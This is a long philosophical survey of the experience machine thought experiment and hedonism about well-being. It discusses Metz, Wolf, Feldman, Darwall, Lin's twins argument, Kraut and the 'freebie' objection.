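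Metz (2009), in *Happiness and Meaningfulness*, lists life in an experience machine as a case of "meaningless happiness", along with the contentment of people who falsely believe their partners are faithful. Conversely, he says, people who care for an elderly parent instead of doing something they would enjoy more, or who create great art while severely depressed, have meaning without much happiness. By happiness he means pleasant experience, and he argues that it differs from meaning in several ways. We can admire people for helping others or creating something, but not merely for feeling good. Vincent van Gogh's life became more meaningful through the recognition and influence his work gained after his death, but this did not make him any happier.

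Metz holds that saving your children, for example, can be worth dying for, and that dying for them could make your life more meaningful. But he denies that your own happiness could ever be worth dying for, though death might be welcome as an escape from misery. If people will die for something that gives their lives meaning, it makes sense that they would turn down a pleasant life for it. A hedonist needs reasons for refusing that are both strong and common. The desire for a meaningful life seems to be a strong one, and Wolf thinks it is common too. She describes the interest in living a life that others could see as worthwhile as "pervasive, even if not universal".

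It is hard to revise the thought experiment so that life on the machine would be meaningful. Nozick's result machine looks like an attempt, because the cure you dream of discovering would save real patients. Wolf imagines that Sisyphus's stone-rolling happens to scare off vultures that would have attacked a nearby community. She doubts that this adds meaning to his life if he neither knows nor cares. A person attached to the result machine does care about the patients, so she is closer to a meaningful life than Sisyphus is. But she still hasn't done anything for them. Metz argues that meaning belongs mainly to actions, and that what a mad scientist makes you do is not an action of the right kind. For her life to have that kind of meaning, the machine would have to let her make her own choices and carry them out in the world, which would remove most of the illusion.

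This shows that meaning is different from pleasure, which critics of hedonism already believe. Metz does not claim that meaning is separate from well-being, and in a note he allows that well-being may be largely objective (independent of how a person feels). A hedonist must also claim that meaning does the person no good in itself.

Wolf does not supply such a reason. She says a meaningful life is good for the person who lives it, partly because fulfilment feels good. A hedonist can agree with that much. But she also thinks we need our lives to be connected to something of independent value, and that we can't satisfy this need just by believing they are, any more than we can stop being alone by believing we have company. Her earlier essay on what self-interest consists in, *Happiness and Meaning* (1997), argues that meaningfulness is an important element of a good life.

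A life full of unselfish love can be in a person's own interest. A cellist may practise for the sake of the music, without a thought for herself, and be better off for having something she loves so much. Practising may be part of her own good even though that is not why she does it. So even if we knew that someone had refused the machine purely out of love for her work, we would not know whether giving up that work would have been bad for her. Her refusal would not be evidence either way.

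Wolf also offers a reason for wanting meaning that sounds less like self-interest. She points out that no one's own perspective is privileged in the universe, and that a life connected to things of independent value fits this fact. *Is the desire for a meaningful life a selfless desire?* takes her to mean that people who pursue only their own satisfaction live as if nothing else mattered. Someone who refused the machine for this reason would be trying to live in a way that fits her actual place in the world, and might not expect to gain anything by it.

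### A better life for me to live

Kawall thinks it is common sense that we can value many things besides our own well-being, and that these commitments can compete with it. He doesn't need to decide which of them is behind a refusal. A parent may value a child's welfare more than her own. A scientist may give up many valuable experiences to work in the laboratory. In Kawall's most extreme case, a soldier throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades, and we would naturally say he sacrificed his own well-being for theirs.

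James Griffin, whom Kawall accuses of misrepresenting mental state theories, describes his own preferences in a passage that Sumner quotes in full. Griffin imagines that a personal despot could give him more desirable states of mind than he manages to get for himself. He would still want to be his own master, at least if the despot's record was not much better than his. If he were surrounded by brilliant actors who pretended to love him, he would rather have their authentic reactions, however bitter. He says he would prefer these "because it would make for a better life for me to live," not for reasons of morality, beauty or nobility.

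Griffin directly denies that other values explain his preference. Kawall nevertheless compares him to the soldier, because he thinks Griffin would sacrifice some of his well-being for genuine relationships if he had to choose. Silverstein complains that Griffin gives no argument, and thinks we should be wary of such confidence when it is so hard to tell which values our intuitions come from.

Sumner objects more precisely that a life with more moral, aesthetic or perfectionist value is in that respect a better life for Griffin to live, so the phrase does not pick out Griffin's own good. The grammar supports Sumner. If I tell you that famine relief would be a worthier cause for you to support, I don't mean that supporting it would benefit you. Griffin may well have meant that the life would be better *for him*, but his words are also true of a life he lives that is better only in some other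 way.

Griffin's list of rejected explanations is also incomplete. When Wolf visits her brother, she isn't moved by duty, beauty or nobility, and she doesn't think visiting him is better for her either. Someone could rule out everything on Griffin's list and still prefer real friends simply because he loves them.

But people often know why they want things. If a careful philosopher considers the obvious alternatives and reports that his reason is his own good, his report is some evidence that he is right. Silverstein offers no evidence that Griffin in particular has mistaken another kind of value for his own good. He doesn't have to, because he aims to weaken the case against hedonism, not to prove hedonism true. He accepts that other values only lessen the force of our intuitions about the machine, and that we still seem to have strong views about what benefits people.

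### What could settle the disagreement

Kawall says that cases like Griffin's tempt us to think that more than mental states must matter to well-being because we imagine how the person would feel. The soldier would probably have felt guilty for the rest of his life if he had not jumped on the grenade, and Griffin would be devastated to learn that he had been living in a pleasant deception. We then count this imagined suffering against the deception, even though it never happens in the story. If Kawall is right, people should become less inclined to think that the deceived person is badly off as they take in that he will never find out. If they remain just as convinced, we have reason to doubt his explanation.

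Cases in which the other values are absent would also help. Wolf mentions people who love solving puzzles all day, and she doesn't think that this makes their lives meaningful. It isn't especially moral, beautiful or excellent either. If people thought that someone like this would be worse off solving the same sudokus in the machine, none of the explanations above would account for it. If they thought that it would make no difference to him, that would not help hedonists much, because many of their critics think that real friendship and achievement are good for people but see no comparable benefit in real sudoku.

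A better test would include something that might benefit the person. For example, a man might spend his evenings drinking with four companions and telling them the same jokes. These evenings do nobody else any good, and nobody would call them noble. In one version, his companions are fond of him, and in another, they find him tiresome and come for the free drinks, but he never learns this. If you feel sorry for him in the second version, it is probably not because his life is less beautiful or excellent than he thinks. A lack of meaning is a possible explanation, since Wolf counts friendships among the things that can give a life meaning. But we usually pity people because things are going badly for them, not just because their lives amount to little. Your pity therefore favours Griffin's view, provided that you aren't imagining the man finding out.

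## Can the choice be redesigned so that only one person's good is at stake?

Changing the story can remove the duties that keep people out of the machine, but not the passivity and illusion that make a life in it look unworthy. Critics of hedonism can instead change the person who chooses. If she considers only her own good, we should be able to learn something about it from her refusal. In *What we learn from the experience machine*, Feldman constructs such a chooser step by step and argues that she does not help the critic. Other philosophers keep ordinary people as the choosers but ask what they would want for someone they love.

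### Feldman's choosers

An ordinary person might refuse because she thinks the machine will break down, in which case we learn only that she doesn't trust it. So Feldman supposes that the chooser is certain the machine works. She might still refuse for her children's sake, so he next supposes that she cares only about her own welfare.

She could still choose badly. She might be repelled by the electrodes, prefer her present life just because it is familiar, or fail to grasp how much happiness the machine offers. The third chooser is therefore also fully rational. She compares the two lives calmly and picks the one she believes is better for her.

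But her belief might be false. Perhaps hedonism is true, and she has never accepted it because she grew up thinking that people who live among illusions are badly off. She could then reason well from everything she knows and still be wrong about her own good. Feldman avoids this problem by imagining a chooser who prefers one life to another only if it is in fact better for her.

If *this* chooser prefers her real life to the machine, then her real life is better for her and hedonism is false. But we can't ask her what she prefers, and we can't infer it from what we would choose, since we sometimes prefer what is worse for us. We could work out her preference only from what is good for her, which is the point in dispute. A hedonist will say that she plugs in, and a critic who says that she refuses is assuming that hedonism is false.

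Feldman therefore presents critics with a dilemma. We know that ordinary people refuse, but their refusal doesn't show which life is better for them. The ideal chooser's refusal would show this, but anyone who says she would refuse begs the question.

In 1989 Nozick warned readers not to answer from a theory they already held. He had hedonists in mind, but a critic who already believes that reality benefits people, and deduces from this that the ideal chooser will refuse, makes the same mistake. No one can avoid this mistake when using the ideal chooser.

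Nozick's remedy of noticing your first impulse fits badly with the earlier steps in Feldman's series, because a first impulse comes before you have had time to set aside your family or your dislike of the tank. Suppose a woman first says no and an hour later says yes. If she changed her mind because she remembered that she was a hedonist, her first answer is better evidence. If she changed it because she realised she had been thinking about her sister, her second answer is better. So you need to know why your answer changed before you can tell which one is better evidence.

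A separate problem is that a chooser who cares only about her own welfare may have less to lose than we do. Darwall (2002), in *Welfare and Rational Care*, finds it "virtually unimaginable" that self-concern could be a person's only concern. Such a person would love no friend for his own sake and would care about her work only for what she got out of it. Many critics of hedonism think that love and absorbing work are part of what makes a life good for someone. If they are right, her real life is already a poor one, and the machine might be better for her even if it would be worse for most of us. Even if she chose correctly, her choice could be a bad guide to what is good for people with ordinary attachments.

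### Proof or evidence

Critics need Feldman's last chooser only if a refusal has to guarantee that the real life is better. The third chooser can be wrong about her own good, but her refusal can still be evidence, just as juries can learn from witnesses who might be wrong.

Philosophers of well-being usually work with evidence that falls short of proof. Heathwood describes cases, considers how they strike him, and counts his reactions for or against a general theory. He feels quite confident that a man in a terminal coma is no better off for having a slightly healthier kidney. He is also inclined to think, though with less confidence, that the man would benefit from waking for a moment and being happy to see his family. He uses both reactions as evidence, although neither is conclusive.

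We can treat the third chooser's refusal the same way. Suppose people who think calmly about their own good, with all the facts, are right 70% of the time about which of two lives is better for them. If you started undecided between the real life and the machine, one such refusal should make you 70% confident that the real life is better. Five refusals from people who reached their views independently should make you almost 99% confident.

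How much the five refusals show depends greatly on whether the people formed their views independently. If they all took their view from the same source, their refusals together are no better evidence than one. If painful experiences of deception have shaped everyone's beliefs about what is good for them, as Silverstein thinks they have shaped our desires, asking more people won't correct the error.

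A hedonist could also reject the figure of 70%. People have hardly any experience of deceptions that never cause pain, so perhaps their judgements about such cases are no better than guesses. That might be true, but the hedonist would need an argument for it, and Feldman's dilemma doesn't provide one. The dilemma shows that a choice can't *prove* hedonism false, but refusals by the right sort of people could still make hedonism less likely.

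However, the right sort of people are hard to find. We can tell real people to assume that the machine works and to think only of themselves, but we can't make them do it, and it is hard to check whether they do. We would also be using their choice only as a sign of what they believe is good for them, which is an indirect way of finding out.

### Choosing for someone you love

In the other redesign, one person chooses a life for someone else. A mother who considers what would be best for her daughter doesn't have to imagine being completely selfish. The daughter keeps her friends, her work and everything else she cares about, and only the mother has to concentrate on the daughter's good, which parents are used to doing.

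Offering parents the machine itself for their children would bring in new distractions. A father who plugs his son in makes a major decision that the son may have wanted to make for himself, and he will never talk to his son again. If he refuses, he may be respecting his son's independence or sparing himself the loss.

Nozick avoids both problems in one example by asking only what we would *wish* for our children. In the example, a grown child is happy but deceived by critics, spouse and children. The parent doesn't have to decide anything or give anyone up. Nobody can object that the life is passive either, because there is no tank and the child really paints and raises a family.

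Nozick also explains what he thinks the deceived person is missing. A man who is happy about his wife's fidelity is happy that she *is* faithful, as he believes, and not merely that he thinks she is. He also wants it to be true. This describes his state of mind well, and a hedonist can accept all of it. The deceived man's desire is unsatisfied, but we still need a reason to think that this makes him worse off.

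The parent's wish is supposed to supply that reason, so we need to know what else might explain it. If the critics are snickering, the paintings are probably bad, and the parent may wish for a child who paints well. An unfaithful spouse is doing wrong, and the parent may simply want that not to happen. We can change the example to remove both explanations. Imagine a woman whose husband stopped loving her years ago. He has never told her because he doesn't want to hurt her, and he is so considerate that she will never guess. He isn't cruel to her, and she is as generous and admirable as she would be in a happy marriage.

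I would expect her mother, if she knew, to wish for her daughter's sake that he loved her. Few of the usual alternative explanations account for this wish. The mother may be imagining the day her daughter finds out, as Kawall would suspect, and a parent can hardly avoid that. But if she still has the wish when she isn't imagining that day, it looks like a judgement about her daughter's own good.

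Some of our wishes for our children are harder to interpret. Nozick also asks readers whether they would prefer their children to have lives in which happiness steadily increases or steadily declines, if the total happiness were the same. Most of us would choose the life that improves. He thinks we would even give up some happiness to get a life's "narrative direction" right. An improving life may be better for the child, or it may just make a better story, and thinking about a child instead of ourselves doesn't tell us which.

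### What caring for someone involves

Darwall makes the connection between love and well-being part of the definition of well-being. On his account, what is good for someone is what one ought to want for her for her own sake, insofar as one cares about her. The phrase "for her own sake" matters because someone could come to want another person's good out of habit or whim, as John Stuart Mill thought people come to want money for itself. If things went badly for that person, he would be frustrated at not getting what he wanted, whereas someone who cared about her would be sad for *her*.

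The word "ought" matters too, because parents can want the wrong things. If a father wants his son to become a dictator so that the father can live out his own ambitions, he doesn't want it for his son's sake. Even a devoted parent can be mistaken about what to want for their child.

Darwall has a good reason for starting from care rather than from people's own preferences. He describes a depressed man who stays in bed though he knows he would enjoy an evening with friends. The man agrees that going out would be better for him, but asks "why does that matter?" He doesn't think he is worth caring about. A friend who cares about him can see that his good matters, even when he can't. Someone in his condition might turn down the experience machine because he felt he didn't deserve to be happy. His refusal would not be evidence against the machine, and we would do better to ask a friend who cares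 about him.

One might object that Darwall has this backwards, and that we want things for people because those things are good for them. He considers a comparison with belief. We ought to believe what is true, but being true isn't the same as being what we ought to believe, and welfare might work the same way. In reply, he imagines two people who care about a novelist who happily believes that his book has sold 10,000 copies, when it has sold 12. They agree about these facts but disagree about whether the false belief is good for him. Darwall thinks they can only be disagreeing about whether to want it for his sake.

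Defining well-being by care also looks circular, since caring about someone seems to involve wanting her to fare well. Darwall replies that we can recognise care without defining it, because it is a real psychological state. We often explain why someone wants another person's good by saying that he cares about her, never the other way round. That is true, but the idea of care still seems to include the idea of welfare. It is very hard to imagine a mother who cares deeply about her son and doesn't mind at all whether he comes to harm.

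Other philosophers doubt Darwall's definition. Rosati, in work on parenting and personal good, denies that Darwall has given an analysis of welfare. Griffin (2006), in *Darwall on Welfare as Rational Care*, is unsure whether "welfare", "interest", "benefit" and Darwall's other synonyms express a single notion. If they don't, two parents could both be thinking about what is good for their child but have different things in mind.

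Darwall's definition is neutral about the experience machine. The novelist's friends both love him, but one is glad that he is enjoying himself and the other wishes that he had readers. This is the same argument that the hedonist and the critic are having. The definition clarifies what they disagree about, but we can't use it to decide who is right. Darwall himself says that it is a theory of what "good for someone" means, not of which things are good for people.

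Velleman, in *Beyond Price*, also begins with love but reaches a more definite conclusion. He holds that a person's good is what it makes sense to want for him out of love, namely that he express his capacities fully. Someone floating in a tank can't do that. But a hedonist can also begin with love and say it makes sense to want the person to be happy. Velleman needs a further argument about what we should want for people we love, and the hedonist can dispute it just as she disputes the original judgement about the machine.

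### The crib test

Feldman called a simpler version of the idea the "crib test." A loving parent looks at her newborn baby in the crib and hopes things will go well for him. On this suggestion, welfare is the kind of value she has in mind. The test has some appeal because a newborn has no promises to keep and no one who depends on him, so it is natural to think only of him.

But Feldman came to doubt that the test isolates welfare. He imagines a mother praying beside the crib when a heavenly messenger arrives and offers to grant her prayer, but first asks what she was praying for. The child can have a life high in welfare, but only if he is somewhat immoral, or he can be perfectly virtuous and less well off. She might answer that she was praying for the virtuous life.

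One response is that she was praying for whatever is best for her son and thinks being good is part of it. Some parents do think so, but others would say that they want their son to be good even if he loses something by it, and they don't love him any less. Skelton argues in *Children and well-being* that dedication to the common good might make a child's life more valuable without making the child better off, and that the people raising the child might be right to aim at it.

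Heathwood gives a more everyday case of this conflict. Korva, a student who loves meat, takes a philosophy course and becomes convinced that eating it is seriously wrong. He stipulates that the moral reasons against it are very strong. If she keeps eating meat, she will soon stop worrying and feel good about her life. If she gives it up, she will enjoy her food less, her health will suffer, and she will grow more distant from her friends and family. Heathwood expects us to agree that the first life is better for Korva and that the second is morally better. Her parents could accept this and still hope she gives up meat. He thinks our refusal to encourage our children to live wickedly could likewise be a moral judgement, even if a wicked life were enjoyable and good for the person living it.

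The wording of the wish may help. In *The Folk Concept of the Good Life*, Kneer and Haybron showed 283 people descriptions of two equally content men, one morally good and the other not. In one pair, a slave owner in the early 1800s and a doctor of the same period both have close families, enjoy their hobbies and sleep well. Around three quarters of participants rated the two men as equally happy, and a similar share said the men were doing equally well, but only a small minority thought they led equally good lives. So a parent who says "I just want her to do well" is probably not including her daughter's character in the wish, as she probably would be if she said "I just want her to have a good life."

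Kneer and Haybron also report that in their earlier studies, deception about a betrayal affected whether people judged someone to be doing well, but mostly not whether they judged that person to be happy. If "doing well" expresses the idea of well-being, as they assume, most people ignore a person's morals when judging her well-being but count what others hide from her. This makes it harder to dismiss the wish for an undeceived child as a wish for a virtuous one. Other explanations remain possible, since meaning or dignity might have affected people's answers even if morality didn't.

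Feldman's messenger also threatens Nozick's example less than it threatens the crib test in general. Parents want their children to be good and admirable, but this can explain a preference between two lives only if the child is a better or more admirable person in one of them. The woman with the considerate husband is equally kind whether or not he loves her, so if a messenger offered her mother a choice between the two marriages, the mother could not choose the loving one for the sake of her daughter's virtue.

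The machine is different, because someone in the tank never actually helps anyone or masters anything. A parent who wants her child to be good has a reason to keep him out that may have nothing to do with his welfare. We could tell her to want only what benefits him, but then she would need to know which of her wishes concern his benefit, and the hedonist and the critic disagree about that. Feldman's dilemma therefore applies to the parent as it did to the chooser. The wish for a loving husband is better evidence against hedonism than a refusal to put a child in the machine, though it shows less about how much pleasure is worth giving up for reality.

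Another weakness of the crib test is that the parent doesn't yet know who the baby will be, so she wishes him things that are good for most people. Heathwood describes Ira, a happy autistic man who kept up friendships through his twenties because people had told him to. He got no pleasure from them, never wanted them for their own sake, and needed nothing they brought him. Heathwood thinks they did him no good. Ira's mother probably wished for him to have friends when he was in the crib, but if she loves him and has come to know him, she might have stopped.

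The other mother knows her daughter well too. She knows that her daughter is content and will never find out about her husband, and she probably still wishes that he loved her. One difference is that Ira never cared about having friends, whereas the daughter cares very much whether her husband loves her. If that is why one mother stops wishing and the other doesn't, what we want for people out of love depends partly on what they want for themselves.

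## Does comparing two lives that feel the same avoid the problem?

When people choose for themselves or their children, they are influenced by duties, fears and hopes that may have nothing to do with well-being. Crisp (2006), in *Hedonism Reconsidered*, leaves out the choice and compares two whole lives. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, one person has a rich, pleasant life of her own choosing. She writes a great novel, makes important scientific discoveries, and is brave, witty and loving. The other person has exactly the same experiences, but has them all in an experience machine. Most of us seem to think the real life is better for the person living it, whereas a hedonist has to say the two are equally good. Crisp wants philosophers to take hedonism more seriously, and he treats the machine as one of two objections that caused its decline.

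Hawkins makes this comparison using twins. Molly has a wonderful life in the real world and dies at 100. Neuropsychologists take her sister Polly away at birth and attach her to a machine, where she has the same experiences as Molly, moment for moment. Polly also dies contented at 100, without ever learning the truth.

Both lives are over, so we don't need to worry that the machine might break down. Neither twin gives up a life she has already begun, so status quo bias doesn't arise. We also don't have to decide whether life in the machine is bad, because someone can think that Polly was worse off than Molly but much better off than a real person who was poor, ill and alone.

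### Lin's argument

Lin turned the comparison into an argument. A and B have lives that feel exactly the same, but B's takes place in a machine, and nobody cares about B or depends on him. Weijers and Nicholls (2018) give the argument roughly as follows:

1. A was better off than B.
2. According to hedonism, A was no better off than B.
3. So hedonism is mistaken.

Lin counts only the well-being that people gain while alive, so we can leave open whether A would benefit if her novel became famous after her death.

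The second premise follows from the usual definition of hedonism. In *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being* (2016), Bramble defines hedonism as the view that two beings who felt the same pleasures and pains must also be alike in every aspect of their well-being. But Bramble also describes Feldman's truth-adjusted hedonism, which would let a hedonist reject the premise. On this theory, a pleasure may add more to well-being if the person takes it in something true, so A's delight in her discoveries could count for more than B's delight in imaginary ones. Lin, like some other philosophers, doubts that this is really hedonism. Either way, it is not a mental state theory, because something outside a person's experiences can change how well off she is.

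Geist (2024), in *Is The Experience Machine Fatal to a Utilitarian Conception of Justice?*, explains that Lin gives both lives the same experiences, and so the same amount of pleasure, to rule out answers in which a large gain in pleasure hides the value someone places on reality. For example, suppose a woman thinks that contact with reality is worth 20 points of well-being to her, and Nozick's machine offers her 40 extra points of pleasure. She might plug in even though she isn't a hedonist.

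Lin also starts from a premise about well-being, and makes no claims about what we would choose, should choose, desire or value. He therefore doesn't need to infer what is good for people from what they care about, which is the step Silverstein attacked.

### Does the argument beg the question?

A hedonist may object that the first premise denies hedonism, so only someone who already rejects the theory would accept it. Lin answers that some versions of this objection would count against every valid argument. The premises can't both be true unless hedonism is false, and any reason to believe hedonism is a reason to doubt at least one of them. But every valid argument is related to its conclusion in this way, and many valid arguments don't beg the question.

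A better test, which Lin takes from the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, is whether someone could have a reason to believe the premise without already having a reason to believe the conclusion. The twins argument can pass this test, because a student who has never heard of hedonism could think that Polly missed out on something before learning that a well-known theory implies otherwise. Feldman's ideal chooser fails it, because we can't work out what she would choose without first deciding what is good for her.

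A convinced hedonist may feel that the twins were equally well off, in which case the argument won't persuade him. But Lin, citing the philosopher James Pryor, says that an argument can justify its conclusion even when it can't persuade a particular audience. Lin concludes that the machine provides some reason to reject hedonism but doesn't rule it out. The student has evidence against hedonism, but she might later find stronger evidence for it, or discover that her first reaction was unreliable.

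Crisp thinks evolution may have made such reactions unreliable. On his account, which Bramble summarises, early humans who valued honesty and genuineness were harder to deceive and so understood the world better. Those who cared about accomplishment for its own sake became better hunters, and others rewarded them with goods and status. If we inherited their attitudes, we might feel that Molly was better off whether or not she was.

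Bramble asks Crisp, as he asked Silverstein, which judgements about well-being we can still trust, since evolution presumably gave us our fondness for pleasure too. Lin adds that explaining where our values come from doesn't show which of them are correct. Even if we have our values because they helped our ancestors reproduce, we have no more reason to trust the thought that reproducing is good than to trust our other values. He makes the same point against Silverstein, arguing that even if happiness shaped all our desires, that wouldn't show that only happiness is good for us.

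### The good that a real life does

In *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer offer a simpler explanation. According to the Internet Encyclopedia, they think the real life seems better because it contributes to the world, since only A's discoveries help people. This makes A's life morally better, and we may confuse that with its being better for her.

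The fact that nobody cares about B or depends on him doesn't solve the problem. It means B lets no one down, but A still does good that B doesn't.

Making the pleasures equal also makes the comparison more sensitive to other values, because even a small mistake will break a tie. Suppose hedonism is true, each twin's life is worth 100 points to her, and Molly's also has 50 points of moral and other value. Readers should say that the twins were equally well off. But if they mistakenly count just a tenth of the other value as well-being, they will score Molly at 105 and Polly at 100. If Polly had enjoyed 40 points more pleasure than Molly, the same mistake would still have left her ahead by 140 to 105.

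A critic of hedonism could try to make the twins equal in the good they do. In one such case, scientists study Polly's brain while she is in the machine, and what they learn saves as many lives as Molly's discoveries. If people still think Molly was better off, it isn't because she did more good. But Polly saved those lives just by lying in a tank, so Molly's life may still seem more admirable or meaningful.

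Comparisons without a machine can avoid more of these differences. A woman whose considerate husband has secretly stopped loving her can have a life that feels exactly like the life of a woman whose husband still loves her. Neither woman does more good or is a better person. Philosophers used such pairs before Lin did, and Weijers and Nicholls think Shelly Kagan's story of a deceived businessman makes Lin's version nearly redundant. The machine takes away a person's friends, achievements and knowledge all at once, which makes the contrast more dramatic but also makes it harder to tell what we are reacting to.

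### Do the two lives seem equal?

Bramble thinks that dropping the choice substantially weakens Nozick's objection. Hedonism implies both that twins whose lives feel the same are equal in well-being and that plugging in would be best for someone halfway through life. He finds the first claim much more intuitive.

On the critics' view, this is surprising. If contact with reality is worth more to people than the much greater pleasure Nozick's machine offers, it should certainly be worth something to Molly when the pleasures are equal, so the case against hedonism should be easier to accept, not harder. One explanation of Bramble's reaction is that a person who plugs in at forty leaves behind a marriage, friends and half-finished work, while Polly leaves nothing behind. If so, our reaction to the forty-year-old may partly be loyalty to the people and projects she abandons.

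But Bramble's reaction may be unusual. In a survey by the philosopher R. Rowland, more than 90% of participants favoured the real life. However, the Internet Encyclopedia points out that they weren't given the option of answering that the two lives were equal.

Richard Kraut came to doubt that illusion makes an experience less valuable to the person who has it. Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, lists a 2007 book by Kraut among works that agree with Nozick. But in *Oysters and Experience Machines*, Kraut (2017) defended the view that well-being consists of many goods, all of which are experiences. He isn't a hedonist, because he thinks pleasure is only one of these goods. He imagines a man in the machine who seems to hear a violinist playing Bach in a small hall with perfect acoustics. Kraut thinks the man is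 no worse off for being wrong about where the music comes from.

Kraut also imagines a three-year-old who chooses to spend two years in the machine tasting chocolate cake, and chooses the same again each time she comes out. Her life is poor because it is so narrow, and it would be just as poor if the cake were real and never made her ill. Some people may have a low opinion of the machine because they picture life in it as an endless treat like this. But narrowness can't explain why anyone would think Polly worse off than Molly, since Polly's experiences are just as varied.

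The Bach example is convincing, but its lesson might not apply to everything we enjoy. Suppose the man thinks the violinist is his daughter, who has spent months learning the piece for his birthday. Now it seems to matter that nobody is playing. Kraut lists friends who secretly betray us as a case he has yet to discuss. He gives us good reason to think that some experiences lose no value by being illusory, but the critic only needs to show that some others do.

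Kraut also suggests that even if some goods are not experiences, they might be of a lower order, so that no amount of them could be better than a sufficient amount of good experience. He illustrates this with an oyster that feels a faint pleasure for thousands of years. He thinks its life, however long, will never be as good as the best human lives of about ninety years. On this view, he says, it would make little or no practical difference if well-being included more than experiences.

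That may be so, but even a lower-order good can break a tie. Molly and Polly have the same experiences, so if contact with reality is good for Molly at all, she is better off than Polly and Lin's first premise is true. Anyone who adopts the fallback therefore accepts the argument against hedonism and denies only that its conclusion matters much.

### What Polly lacks

In a later blog post, *Hedonism, the Experience Machine, and Virtual Reality*, Crisp calls the machine a distraction. He imagines a more advanced one that connects many people to the same virtual world. They make their own choices and form friendships there, and climbing the virtual Kilimanjaro takes as much skill and planning as climbing the real one. Crisp thinks many things we value might be available in such a world, and he finds it hard to see why being in the real world should matter in itself.

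This suggests another way to test our reaction to the twins. Suppose other people joined Polly in her machine and became her friends, without changing how anything felt to her. If we then thought she was as well off as Molly, she had lacked friends rather than reality. This would still count against hedonism, because Polly had all the pleasures of friendship before anyone joined her. Crisp agrees that hedonism's fault, if it has one, is that it leaves out values other than pleasantness. He thinks critics could make that point without a machine, for example by comparing two people who have had equal pleasure but unequal knowledge.

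But his comparison is a weaker test of mental state theories than Lin's. Someone who knows more will usually have different thoughts, and a mental state theorist could say that those thoughts are what benefit her. Lin's twins have all the same thoughts, so if Molly is better off, every mental state theory is false.

Hawkins distinguishes two explanations of why Molly might be better off. Suppose that both twins long to visit Japan, and Molly goes while Polly only has the experience of going. Molly might be better off because she really went, or because she knows where she has been, whereas Polly is mistaken about her own life. These explanations have different implications if one woman's wish comes true without her knowing it and another woman knows that hers has failed. The first woman is better off if only the facts count, and the second is better off if only the knowledge counts. Molly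 has both advantages over Polly, so we can't tell from their case which one matters.

The philosophers Andrew Forcehimes and Luke Semrau argue that any such explanation implies differences in well-being where there are none. They consider two ways reality might matter, which are that we want to contribute to it and that we want our experience of it to be accurate. They argue that counting either one towards well-being has this implication.

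To see the problem, suppose two women each spend a happy year planting a wood in a remote valley. Lightning later burns down one of the woods, and neither woman ever hears about it. If contributing to reality is good for people, the woman whose wood burned seems to have ended up worse off. Or suppose two men sit outside one evening enjoying a nightingale's song, but one of them is really listening to a neighbour's recording. If accurate experience is good for people, he has had the worse evening, though many of us would say that he hasn't.

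A critic could answer that only some contact with reality is good for people. Hawkins sees little value in knowing how many ants live in her backyard, and contact with a nightingale may matter no more than that. The critic then has to say which contact counts and why, but failing to do so would leave the theory incomplete without showing that it is false. And the judgement that the two men are equally well off is an intuition about lives that feel the same, just like the judgement that Molly was better off than Polly. Someone who relies on the first can't dismiss the second merely because it is an intuition.

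### The freebie problem

Weijers and Nicholls object to the comparison itself. The real life has everything the machine life has, plus contact with reality. They call an addition with no downside a "freebie", and they argue that anyone who isn't completely certain it is worthless should prefer the life that includes it.

Suppose that a real life and a machine life each contain 100 units of pleasure. You are 99% sure that hedonism is true, but you think there is a 1% chance that contact with reality is also good for people and worth 50 units. The expected value of the real life is then 100 + (0.01 × 50) = 100.5 units, while the machine life is worth 100. If you were choosing for a friend, you should choose the real life, because your friend might gain something by it and would lose nothing. Someone who was certain that hedonism was false would make the same choice, so we can't tell from this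 preference which of the two views a person holds.

Geist puts this in general terms. Let *x* be the value of the experiences, *y* the value of contact with reality, if it has any, and *p* the probability that only experiences count. The machine life is worth *x*, and the real life is worth *x* + *y*(1 − *p*). The real life is worth more whenever *y* is greater than zero and *p* is less than one, so a one-in-a-million doubt about hedonism is enough. The formula assumes that contact with reality can't be bad for people. If you thought there was also a 2% chance that it would make your friend's life 50 units worse, the real life would be worth only 99.5.

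A test like this would seem to count against almost any theory of well-being. Weijers and Nicholls imagine someone who firmly believes that getting what you want is the only thing that makes your life go well. She compares the lives of two people who get what they want equally often, but one feels wonderful throughout and the other feels terrible. She should prefer the happy life in case her theory is wrong. Her preference doesn't refute her theory, just as a hedonist's preference for the real life doesn't refute hedonism.

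They recommend going back to cases in which people must give up some of one good to get more of another. Suppose the machine life contains 110 units of pleasure and the real life still contains 100. If you are 99% sure of hedonism, you should now choose the machine. You should choose the real life only if you think there is more than a 20% chance that reality is worth the 50 units. We can now learn something about your beliefs from your choice, provided you are thinking only of well-being.

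Weijers and Nicholls propose asking people to rate two strangers' lives from 1 to 10 according to how good each was for the person living it. One stranger had very positive experiences in a machine, and the other had slightly positive experiences in reality. They say it is reasonable to reject hedonism unless the vast majority of acceptable answers favour the machine. But even if everyone favoured the machine, hedonism might be false, because contact with reality might be good for people but worth less than the extra pleasure.

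### A judgement instead of a choice

Lin asks how the two lives compare in well-being, not which one you would prefer. If two sealed envelopes each contain £100, and there is a 1% chance that the second also contains a lottery ticket, you should take the second. But if someone asks whether it contains more than the first, you should say that it probably doesn't. Similarly, someone who is 99% sure of hedonism should choose Molly's life for a friend and still say that Molly was probably no better off than Polly. The chance of a freebie gives her a reason to choose the real life, but no reason to accept Lin's first premise.

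Weijers and Nicholls reply that choosing a life, preferring it and having the intuition that it is more valuable are "effectively equivalent" in most cases. The envelopes show that choosing something is different from believing that it is better, but people may still confuse the two. Weijers and Nicholls describe intuitions as gut feelings that are positive or negative but don't come with labels. A reader who feels drawn to Molly's life may not be able to tell whether she thinks Molly was better off or just senses that Molly's life is the safer bet. Stevenson claims more broadly that our judgements about experience machines are calculations of pay-offs and trade-offs, not intuitions about what is good for people.

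Some readers probably do answer this way, especially if they can't say that the lives are equal. Someone who is 99% sure of hedonism would then have to choose between an answer that is probably wrong and one that is almost certainly wrong, so she would say that Molly was better off. Stevenson complains that several earlier experiments on the machine also offered only two answers and didn't let people say they didn't know. If participants could say that the twins were equally well off, someone who is nearly sure of hedonism could say what she believes.

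We could also ask people *how much* worse off Polly was. In the example, the safer bet is worth only half a unit out of 100, so someone who was playing safe should see hardly any difference between the twins. If readers are convinced that Polly missed most of what makes a life good, a 1% doubt about hedonism does not explain their answer well.

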